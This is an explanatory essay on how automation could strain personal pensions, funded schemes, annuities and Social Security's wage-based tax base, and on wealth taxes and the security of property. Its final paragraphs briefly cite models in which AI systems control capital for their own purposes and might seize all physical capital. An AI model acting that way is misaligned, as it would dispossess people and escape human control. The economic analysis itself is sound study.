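Many households own shares and bonds mainly through a pension. A personal account, such as an American 401(k), is worth what its investments are worth. A promised benefit is a set payment for life, backed by a fund that an employer or government must keep large enough to pay it. A pay-as-you-go pension, such as Social Security, comes out of current workers' taxes. Higher interest rates would lower the value of many personal accounts but make promised benefits cheaper to fund. The main danger to pay-as-you-go pensions is the loss of taxable wages.

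### Personal accounts

Financial advisers usually recommend moving from shares to bonds with age, and target-date funds do this automatically. Young workers can make up losses on shares from their future wages, which work somewhat like a safe bond. Older workers have few years of wages left and need their savings soon.

Suppose a fund holds 90% shares for savers in their 30s, 50% at age 65 and 30% at 75. The rest is in bonds that pay out in six years. These bonds lose 36% if the real interest rate rises from 3% to 11%, and gain 19% if it falls to zero. The table shows what $100,000 would become if share prices doubled or halved when the interest rate changed.

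| | 90% shares | 50% shares | 30% shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares double, rates rise | $186,000 | $132,000 | $105,000 |
| Shares double, rates fall | $192,000 | $160,000 | $144,000 |
| Shares halve, rates rise | $51,000 | $57,000 | $60,000 |
| Shares halve, rates fall | $57,000 | $85,000 | $99,000 |

Bonds protect older savers well only if interest rates fall. If share prices rise sharply and interest rates also rise, as could happen under the standard theory of fast growth, the 75-year-old gains very little.

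The fall in the account balance overstates the harm to someone who spends the money slowly. Suppose a 65-year-old has $100,000 in the six-year bonds and wants to spend it evenly over 20 years. At 3%, that provides about $6,700 a year. After rates rise to 11%, the bonds are worth only $64,000, but they provide about $8,000 a year. Much of the money stays invested for longer than six years, so the higher return outweighs the initial loss. A retiree who needs all of the money sooner is worse off.

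The advice to hold more shares when young assumes that wages are safe, so it is weaker if automation could end wages and lower the value of listed shares at the same time.

Lost contributions could matter as much as investment returns. Suppose a 35-year-old earning $70,000 a year saves 10% of that in a retirement account, including the employer's contribution, and the account earns 5% a year after inflation. It reaches about $465,000 at age 65. If wages end after ten years, the account holds $88,000 at that point and grows to only $234,000 by 65. To reach $465,000, it would have to earn 8.7% a year after inflation for the last 20 years. The worker would also have to avoid drawing on the account after wages end, when it holds only about 15 months of former pay.

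Employers' pension contributions have stayed between 4.5 and 5.6% of workers' total compensation since the early 1970s, according to *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026). If that percentage held, contributions would shrink along with wages.

*Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* models an extreme version of this problem, in which wages are the only source of investment and automation holds them down so much that the economy stops growing in the long run. In reality, owners of machines also save, and their savings can eventually pay for all new investment in Edhan and Hellman's model.

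### Promised benefits

Suppose a fund owes $100 million in 12 years. At a discount rate of 4%, it needs $62.5 million today. At 8%, it needs $39.7 million, or 36% less.

Whether the fund ends up with a surplus depends on what it owns. In the table, the fund starts with $62.5 million, and the discount rate then rises from 4% to 8%. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Investments | Value after the rise | Surplus or deficit |
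|---|---|---|
| Only bonds that pay in 12 years | 39.7 | 0 |
| Half bonds, half shares that keep their price | 51.1 | +11.4 |
| Half bonds, half shares that lose half their price | 35.5 | −4.2 |
| Only shares, which lose half their price | 31.2 | −8.5 |

If the rate instead fell to zero, the fund would need the full $100 million today. A fund with half its money in the 12-year bonds would be short by almost $19 million unless its shares rose.

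A fast rise in interest rates can leave a pension fund short of cash even if it improves the fund's finances. In September 2022, yields on British government bonds jumped within days. Many pension funds had borrowed money to match their pension promises with long-term bonds, and their lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed yields up further until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

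A surplus mostly benefits the sponsor, which can stop paying into the fund for years. American law discourages companies from taking the money out. A company that closes an overfunded plan and keeps the surplus pays a 50% penalty tax on top of income tax, though the penalty falls to 20% if the company shares enough of the surplus with workers. Members are usually entitled only to the promised payment, so a $20,000 pension would still pay $20,000 however much the economy grew.

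What that $20,000 buys depends on prices. Most private American pensions do not rise with inflation. At 3% inflation, such a pension loses 45% of its purchasing power over 20 years. If automation made prices fall by 2% a year instead, the pension would buy 50% more after 20 years. A pension fully indexed to inflation would buy about the same in both cases.

Indexing also limits the sponsor's gain from higher interest rates. If the discount rate rises from 4% to 8% only because expected inflation is 4 percentage points higher, indexed payments will grow faster too, and their present value hardly changes. The 36% saving applies to indexed pensions only if the real interest rate rises.

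Members lose part of their pension if the fund has a deficit and the employer cannot fill it. Automation could cause this by letting new competitors bankrupt the employer. In the United States, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer, takes over failed private plans. For single-employer plans that failed in 2025, it guaranteed at most about $89,000 a year to someone retiring at 65. Most members would receive their full pension, but without any future raises linked to growth.

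The federal insurer does not cover the pensions of state and local government workers. After Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, most of its retired city workers took a 4.5% pension cut and lost their yearly inflation increases. A city that relies on taxing wages or wage earners' homes could face the same problem under full automation.

### Annuities and insurers

Retirees without a promised benefit can pay an insurance company a lump sum for an annuity, which is an income for life. Money from customers who die early helps pay those who live long, so the income can be higher than a cautious saver could withdraw alone. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* models the return on a fair annuity as the ordinary return divided by the probability of surviving. If 80% of savers survive to retirement, each survivor gets 25% more than from saving alone.

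The income from an annuity depends heavily on interest rates at the time of purchase. If an insurer expects to pay for 20 years and charges no fees, $100,000 buys about $6,700 a year at a rate of 3% and about $12,600 a year at 11%. Someone who bought just before the rise would receive the lower income for life.

Longer lives, which AI might bring about through better medicine, would raise the insurer's costs. If customers collected payments for 30 years instead of 20, the annuity would cost 32% more to provide at an interest rate of 3%, but only 9% more at 11%. Insurers need to set aside less money now for distant payments when rates are high, so they would be most at risk if lives got longer while rates stayed low.

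Insurers try to hold bonds that pay out when their promised payments come due. Falling interest rates hurt insurers that have promised higher returns than they can earn on new bonds. Seven Japanese life insurers failed between 1997 and 2001, largely for this reason.

Rising rates create a different risk, because customers who are still saving can often cancel their contracts and move to better ones. The insurer then has to sell bonds at a loss. In 2023, Italian regulators temporarily stopped customers of the insurer Eurovita from withdrawing their money. Retirees who already receive an annuity usually cannot cancel, which makes their insurer more stable but prevents them from switching to a better contract.

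Insurers also own corporate and private loans, so they could lose money if automation bankrupted the borrowers. If an American insurer fails, a state guaranty association typically protects at least $250,000 of an annuity's value. These associations collect the money from other insurers, so the protection would be weaker if many insurers failed at once.

### Social Security's tax base

A payroll tax raises

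revenue = tax rate × labor share × output

Workers and employers each pay 6.2% of wages to Social Security, and the self-employed pay 12.4%, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*. If output is 100 and labor's share of it is 60%, a 12.4% tax on all labor income raises 7.44. If the labor share falls to 30% while output grows to 150, the tax raises 5.58, a quarter less. Output would have to double for revenue to stay the same, and revenue would then be half as large relative to the economy.

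The Social Security payroll tax applies to only part of labor income. Wages above $184,500 were exempt in 2026, and so are many fringe benefits. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, reports that the program costs 15.4% of taxable payroll and about 5.3% of GDP, so taxable payroll is about 34% of GDP. If automation concentrated wages among a few very highly paid people, the tax base could shrink even if the labor share did not fall.

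Social Security covers about 186 million workers and pays benefits to more than 71 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Its trustees publish favorable, middle and unfavorable assumptions every year. The table shows those from their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026).

| Assumption | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor compensation in 2035, share of GDP | 62.0% | 61.2% | 60.5% |
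| Long-run productivity growth | 1.93% | 1.63% | 1.33% |
| Real wage growth after 2035 | 1.74% | 1.14% | 0.53% |
| Long-run unemployment | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Long-run real interest rate | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Labor compensation was 58.0% of GDP in 2025, so even the unfavorable case assumes that labor's share will rise. After 2035, all three cases hold the share roughly constant because, according to the Social Security Administration, the trustees expect the shares of labor and other inputs to "tend toward stable proportions in the long run." Yet labor's share averaged 62.1% between 1969 and 2019 and 60.4% between 2007 and 2019. If labor's share stayed at 58.0%, labor income in 2035 would be about 5% lower than in the middle case.

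The Social Security Administration accepts that AI could raise productivity but finds no consensus on how much or for how long. It suggests that AI might help lift growth from its slow recent pace to the rate the trustees already assume. None of the three cases therefore resembles full automation.

The program has a shortfall even under these assumptions. Munnell reports that its retirement fund will run out in 2032, when incoming revenue will cover 78% of promised benefits. For a typical worker retiring at 65, benefits would drop from about 36% of earlier earnings to 29%. Immediately raising the payroll tax by 4.42 percentage points would close the gap for 75 years.

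Munnell thinks the true gap may be larger. The trustees slightly raised their forecast of productivity growth for the next decade, to 1.62% a year, while the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.3%. The trustees also assume shorter lifespans than other government agencies do.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base is safe because displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labor market permanently. That forecast is reasonable for partial automation, since most workers displaced by it in the past have found other jobs. Under full automation, most displaced workers would have no other jobs to find.

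### How benefits follow wages and prices

Social Security adjusts new retirees' past earnings for average wage growth, then raises their benefits each year with consumer prices. A fall in wages would therefore reduce future retirees' benefits, while people already retired would keep their purchasing power as long as the program could pay their benefits.

Average wages can also be a poor guide to what the program collects. If half of all workers lost their jobs and the rest kept the same pay, the average wage would not change, but payroll-tax revenue would fall by half. New retirees with full careers would still be entitled to the same benefits.

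*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) points out that benefits would fall for people with shorter careers. The formula averages earnings over a worker's 35 highest-earning years and counts missing years as zero. Under the 2026 formula, someone who earned $70,000 a year for 35 years, in wage-adjusted terms, would receive about $2,610 a month at full retirement age. Someone who earned it for only 15 years would receive about $1,550, which is 41% less, after paying 57% less in taxes. People who work for less than ten years generally get no retirement benefit of their own.

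Guaranteed benefits would also raise contributions for the remaining workers. Morsomme, Alonso-García and Devolder (2024) explain in *Intergenerational risk sharing in pay-as-you-go pension schemes* that workers bear the entire cost of an aging population if benefits stay fixed. If three workers support each retiree and the pension is 40% of the average wage, the contribution rate is 13.3%. If machines then replace half the workers, the rate doubles to 26.7%, which gives employers another reason to choose machines.

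### Models of aging and public finance

People aged 65 and over made up 17% of the US population in 2022 and could make up 23% by 2050. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* finds that AI raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable, and that wages fall only if AI can replace labor much more readily than standard estimates suggest. Automation could therefore help fund state pensions for a while and undermine them later.

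Jimeno and Basso, in *From Secular Stagnation to Robocalypse?*, are less optimistic. Their model has a trade-off between inventing new things and automating existing work, so low birth rates and aging reduce both the growth of output per person and labor's share of income. An aging country could then have more retirees and a smaller tax base.

The government's overall budget could improve even as payroll taxes fall short. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* describes a model in which an exceptional rise in productivity cuts the yearly federal deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives and a shift of income from wages to less heavily taxed capital could limit the gain.

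Dynan and colleagues estimate how that shift would affect federal debt. In their most disruptive scenario, AI adds 1 percentage point to yearly productivity growth and displaces 6% of workers, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. After 30 years, federal debt is lower than in official projections by 49% of GDP. If the richest fifth received the extra income partly as wages, the reduction would be 94% of GDP. The difference arises because Dynan and colleagues assume a 15% tax rate on the extra capital income, but 25.9% on the mixture of wages and capital income.

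Much of the budget improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, including pensions linked to prices. Congress might raise those pensions. It would have to change the law before Social Security could use the extra income-tax revenue to cover its shortfall.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), Bastani, Graetz and colleagues find the same tension in Europe, where taxes take about 37% of labor income and 20% of capital income. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but wages rise by only 2.8%. If public services grow with demand, budget deficits increase by 0.87% of GDP.

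That figure assumes that pensions and other cash benefits, worth 17.6% of output, grow as fast as the economy. If they follow wages instead, their share of output falls by about 1.5 percentage points, and if they follow prices, it falls by about 2 points. Either saving more than covers the larger deficit, but pensioners fall behind everyone else. The model also assumes that everyone keeps a job, and the scenario is far from full automation.

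### Pensions without a payroll tax

Governments could pay pensions from taxes on all income. In the earlier example, a 7.44% tax on both labor and capital income would raise the same 7.44 at first. After output grew to 150, it would raise 11.2 regardless of the labor share, twice as much as the payroll tax. Retirees could then share in the growth if the government raised benefits. The cost of employing people would also fall. According to Dynan and colleagues, it would fall by roughly 15% if the United States abolished all its payroll taxes.

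Such a change would replace the risk of disappearing wages with the risk that owners avoid the tax or persuade governments to cut it. It would also weaken the link between work and benefits. Dynan and colleagues note that many Americans regard Social Security as something they have earned, which protects it politically. A country can do without this link, though. New Zealand pays its state pension out of general taxes to anyone who has lived there long enough.

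### Countries with large funds

Pension funds and accounts in Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia hold assets worth more than a year of national output. Germany and Italy have much smaller funds and rely mainly on pay-as-you-go pensions. German workers and employers together pay 18.6% of wages, up to a limit, and the federal budget covers more than a fifth of the cost.

The table compares two imaginary countries that each spend 10 on pensions when output is 100. Germany and Italy are closer to the first, and the Netherlands and Australia to the second. As before, output grows by half and the labor share falls from 60% to 30%, so payroll-tax revenue falls by a quarter.

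| | 8 from payroll taxes, 2 from funds | 3 from payroll taxes, 7 from funds |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 |
| Fund income rises as fast as all capital income | 11.3 | 20.6 |
| Fund income stays the same | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Fund income halves | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The country with large pension funds does better unless its investments do very badly. The figure of 20.6 is probably too high, because much of the new capital income would go to people who paid for new machines, and workers without wages could not add to their funds.

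Automation's effect on a funded pension also depends on the type of pension. Dutch funds have traditionally aimed to pay a set pension, but most are switching, ahead of a 2028 deadline, to pensions that depend more directly on investment returns. Their members will therefore share more of the gains and losses from automation.

Tax systems and ownership add to the differences. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, the deficit grows by 0.41% of output in Luxembourg but 1.43% in Slovakia, mainly because Slovakia taxes labor much more heavily than capital. For the European Union, the increase would be 2.9% of output if foreigners owned all the new machines and paid tax only in their own countries. A pension fund with shares in foreign AI companies could recover some of the income from those machines for its members.

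Personal pension accounts distribute the gains from automation unequally. *Public pensions in the age of automation* finds that when these gains come as higher returns on capital, they go disproportionately to high-skilled workers, who depend less on public pensions. Australian employers pay 12% of wages into workers' accounts, so someone who never had a job would have no account, though they could still qualify for a means-tested state pension. The Norwegian state owns an oil fund worth about $2 trillion and could use the fund's income to support people who had never earned a wage.

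## Taxes, redistribution and the security of ownership

An asset is worth only as much as its owner can expect to keep. Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, so a falling labor share would push their governments toward taxing owners instead. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = L / (1 + εL)

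- L is labor's share of income.
- ε is how strongly people cut back their work when a tax reduces their pay.

If ε is 0.5, the tax could raise up to 46% of output at a labor share of 60%, but less than 10% at a labor share of 10%.

### How a tax changes the price

A tax on an asset's income lowers D in the price formula. A yearly tax on its market value works like a higher discount rate.

- With a tax at rate t on income, P = (1 − t)D / (r − g).
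- With a yearly tax at rate w on market value, P = D / (r + w − g).

The wealth-tax formula holds because the owner receives D plus the rise in price, gP, pays wP in tax, and needs the remainder to equal a return of rP. The table shows three assets that will each pay $4 next year, valued at a discount rate of 6%.

| Growth of income | Price without tax | With a 25% income tax | With a 1% wealth tax |
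|---|---|---|---|
| −6% | $33 | $25 | $31 |
| 2% | $100 | $75 | $80 |
| 5% | $400 | $300 | $200 |

The income tax lowers every asset's price by a quarter. The wealth tax lowers the price of the shrinking asset by 8% and that of the fastest-growing asset by half, because buyers of the fastest-growing asset pay mostly for distant income and owe the tax every year while they wait. AI shares and scarce land would be especially sensitive to a wealth tax.

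Prices fall as soon as buyers expect a tax. If a 50% income tax were certain to start in ten years, the $100 share would cost $66 today. If buyers thought the tax had an even chance of passing, the share would cost $83. These figures assume that buyers can earn the same return, untaxed, on another asset. If the tax covered every asset, they would have no untaxed alternative, so prices would probably fall less.

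Owners of machines can eventually pass much of a tax on to customers and workers. Suppose a machine costs $100 to build and earns $6 a year, which a 25% tax cuts to $4.50. The machine's price falls to $75, and nobody builds another until enough machines have worn out to raise earnings to $8. That leaves $6 after tax, so the price returns to $100. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues on similar grounds that taxing capital hurts workers for as long as production needs them.

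Landowners cannot pass the tax on this way, because the supply of land is fixed. Whoever owns the land when buyers first expect the tax bears the loss, because later buyers pay less for the land.

A consumption tax also taxes existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate c is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy of c/(1 + c) on existing wealth. If the rate is 50%, a $100 share still sells for $100, but the money buys a third less. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes, which would be equivalent to a 27% levy on existing wealth plus a tax on wages.

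### Which assets a state can reach

Land and houses are the easiest assets to tax because they cannot move and public registers list their owners. But homeowners are also a large group of voters. In recent years, Norway's wealth tax has counted most of a main home's value at only 25% of the market price, but listed shares at 80%. Such discounts narrow the tax base. *Wealth taxes and high net worth individuals in Europe* (2025) concludes that earlier wealth taxes raised little because of narrow bases and low thresholds, not large-scale emigration.

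Listed shares are easy to assess for tax because they have a public price and brokers know who owns them. But owners can emigrate, and companies can build their next factory elsewhere. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 100% return, it takes a year at most.

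Stakes in private companies are hard to value, and their owners may lack the cash to pay a tax. As a remedy for false valuations, Japan's postwar levy let the government buy any asset at the price its owner had declared, according to O'Donovan's *One-off wealth taxes* (2021). France let companies pay its 1945 levy in shares. According to Brassac's *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* (2026), they paid a little more than half of their 15.4 billion francs that way.

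Pensions have tax advantages and, in many countries, protection from creditors. But a few funds hold the savings of millions of people, so a single law can redirect those savings. Argentina took over private pension accounts worth about $30 billion in 2008. In 2014, Poland moved 51.5% of its private pension funds' assets to the state system and gave savers claims to future state pensions in return.

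The security of foreign assets depends on at least two governments. Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, and France requisitioned foreign assets in 1947 to help pay for reconstruction.

Few countries tax total wealth every year. *Wealth taxes and high-net-worth individuals in Europe* lists active wealth taxes in Spain, Switzerland and Norway, while France replaced its own with a tax on real estate alone. The United States has no federal wealth tax, but for deaths in 2026, its estate tax takes 40% of what a person leaves above $15 million. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use, but that rule does not generally protect them from ordinary taxes.

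### Proposals and their effects on owners

Trammell and Patel favor a global tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. They accept that it would discourage saving, and that less saving would do more damage than it does today because growth would depend on accumulating machines. Small investors might pay nothing, and could buy shares at lower prices if large owners had to sell.

The tax would have to be global because robot factories could operate almost anywhere, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. The closest existing arrangement is a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules.

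Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving.

A **land-value tax** would not reduce the supply of land, but it cannot raise more than the land's rent, which is currently too small a share of income to offset extreme inequality. It could still take a lot from an individual owner. The $400,000 house described earlier, whose site is worth $160,000, would lose $128,000 in value if the tax took 80% of land rent.

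**Taxes on AI services.** Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI use only when the customer is a final consumer, because a tax on business use would discourage production. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect revenue from a tax on tokens to shrink relative to the economy. In their model, software becomes abundant, and most income goes to the owners of the computers and robots that run it.

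Governments could also slow automation by capping the number of robots and chips and auctioning permits to build them, a plan that Growiec and colleagues discuss. If a cap doubled the yearly earnings of a $100 machine from $6 to $12, and investors still required a 6% return, the machine would be worth $200 and a permit to build one would be worth $100. The auction would give that $100 to the public. Owners of existing machines would keep the same gain unless they also had to buy permits.

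A robot tax can encourage companies to invent tools that help workers. Korinek and Lockwood note that the tax stops having this effect once labor has lost most of its value, but taxes on owners can still raise money.

**Public funds.** A government that buys shares at the market price does not directly hurt existing shareholders. If it makes a company issue 25 free shares to a public fund for every 100 existing ones, the fund owns 20% of the company and each existing share loses a fifth of its value. The United States has begun a small program that buys shares, depositing $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born from 2025 through 2028.

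**Cash transfers.** The effect of a universal payment on owners depends on who pays for it. Suppose all income comes from capital and averages $100,000 per household. If the government taxes this income at 40% and shares the revenue equally, a household without capital receives $40,000. A household with ten times the average capital earns $1 million, pays $400,000 in tax and receives the same $40,000, leaving it with $640,000.

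A public fund that held 40% of all capital for citizens would produce the same incomes as the tax. However, the tax is exposed to evasion and lobbying every year, while the fund already owns its assets. Growiec and colleagues would prohibit citizens from selling their stakes in such a fund, since ownership could otherwise become concentrated again.

### What the models find

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies under partial and full automation. They find that under full automation, physical capital eventually receives all income, so lasting reductions in inequality require public ownership of capital or cash payments funded by taxing it. Taxes on consumption, land and energy have weaker effects. The model does not specify people's preferences or the structure of markets, so it is better for comparing policies than for predicting the size of their effects.

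Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes while people remain the main consumers. In their model without labor, a very high consumption tax with equal payments to everyone could bring consumption close to equality without discouraging investment. In practice, tax evasion would become a problem at much lower rates, and a tax on capital income could then help. Trammell and Patel add that a flat consumption tax would still let ownership become completely concentrated.

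If AI systems controlled capital and used it for their own purposes, a tax on human consumption would leave most of the economy untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing resource, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. In a variant with a 20% return on capital, it is about 11%.

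### Levies after the Second World War

Several governments have taken a large part of private wealth without abolishing private property. The table combines figures from Brassac and O'Donovan.

| Levy | Rate on wealth | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1945 | 5% | Raised 21% of 1945 national income |
| France, 1945 | 3% to 20% | Total bills of 12% of 1945 national income |
| West Germany, 1952 | 50% | Total bills of about 60% of 1952 national income |

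The French figure includes a separate levy of up to 100% on wartime gains. Deductions reduced the average bill on taxable wealth to 3.7%, and inflation of about 50% a year eroded the real value of the payments. They came to 2.1% of national income in 1946 and 0.3% in 1948. Brassac found no major asset sales as a result.

West Germans could spread their payments over about 30 years. Inflation and rapid growth made the fixed installments easier to afford, and average revenue fell from 2.2% of national income in the 1950s to 0.3% in the 1970s. A tax with a high headline rate can therefore cost owners much less than it appears to.

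Eichengreen argues in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* that democracies usually fail at capital levies because debate gives owners time to move their capital. Japan succeeded under American occupation, raising over 10% of a year's national income. O'Donovan replies that Eichengreen left out the European levies after 1945, including West Germany's, which a democratic parliament negotiated. That example refutes the claim that only undemocratic governments can succeed, but postwar Europe also had capital controls. Most of its levies taxed wealth at its value on a past date, so it was too late for owners to hide or move it.

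Owners also have to believe that a levy will not be repeated. A war gives a government a convincing reason to impose a levy once, but the loss of wages would create a permanent need for revenue, so investors might expect further levies and pay less for assets.

### Keeping property without economic leverage

A deed or share certificate protects its owner only if registries, courts and police enforce it. Governments have had practical reasons to protect ordinary people's property, because they have needed those people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Trammell and Patel discuss the argument that democracy spread because industrialization gave workers economic power. If machines removed that power, workers might lose political power too, and a ruling group with robotic security forces could seize small owners' property and lose little by it.

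Many people without economic leverage already own property securely. Retired people, for example, keep their homes and shares although they no longer work. This shows that courts can protect the property of people who produce little, but those courts operate in a society that still depends on workers.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation if people deliberately preserved it. They suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might keep political power through their ability to cause disruption. As long as elections decide policy, large owners have more reason to fear taxes than small owners do.

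California's 2026 election shows that large owners can defend their wealth against taxes. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth (Kaplow, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, 2026). Opponents spent $378 million, over ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). Voters rejected the proposition and passed another measure that makes such taxes much harder to enact (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026).

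Spending may not explain the whole result, since opponents also warned that the tax would drive rich people out of the state. The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026).

Large and small owners also share an interest in secure title. Someone with ten shares in a company has the same kind of legal claim as someone with ten million, so a court that canceled the small holding would alarm the large shareholder too. This protection is weaker for assets that mainly small owners hold, such as cheap houses and state-run pension accounts.

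States have often taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's. Henry VIII closed about 800 English religious houses between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. Nazi Germany imposed a levy on Jews in 1938 that reached 25% of their assets, and Turkey's 1942 wealth tax targeted non-Muslim minorities. Inflation can also take wealth without changing anyone's legal title. When prices rise 50% a year, as they did in France, a fixed payment loses 70% of its purchasing power in three years.

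Growiec and colleagues consider two cases in which AI systems control capital themselves. If the systems respect human property, people keep what they own, but their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. If they do not respect it, they could take all physical capital, and human tax policy and legal titles would no longer determine who receives the income from that capital.
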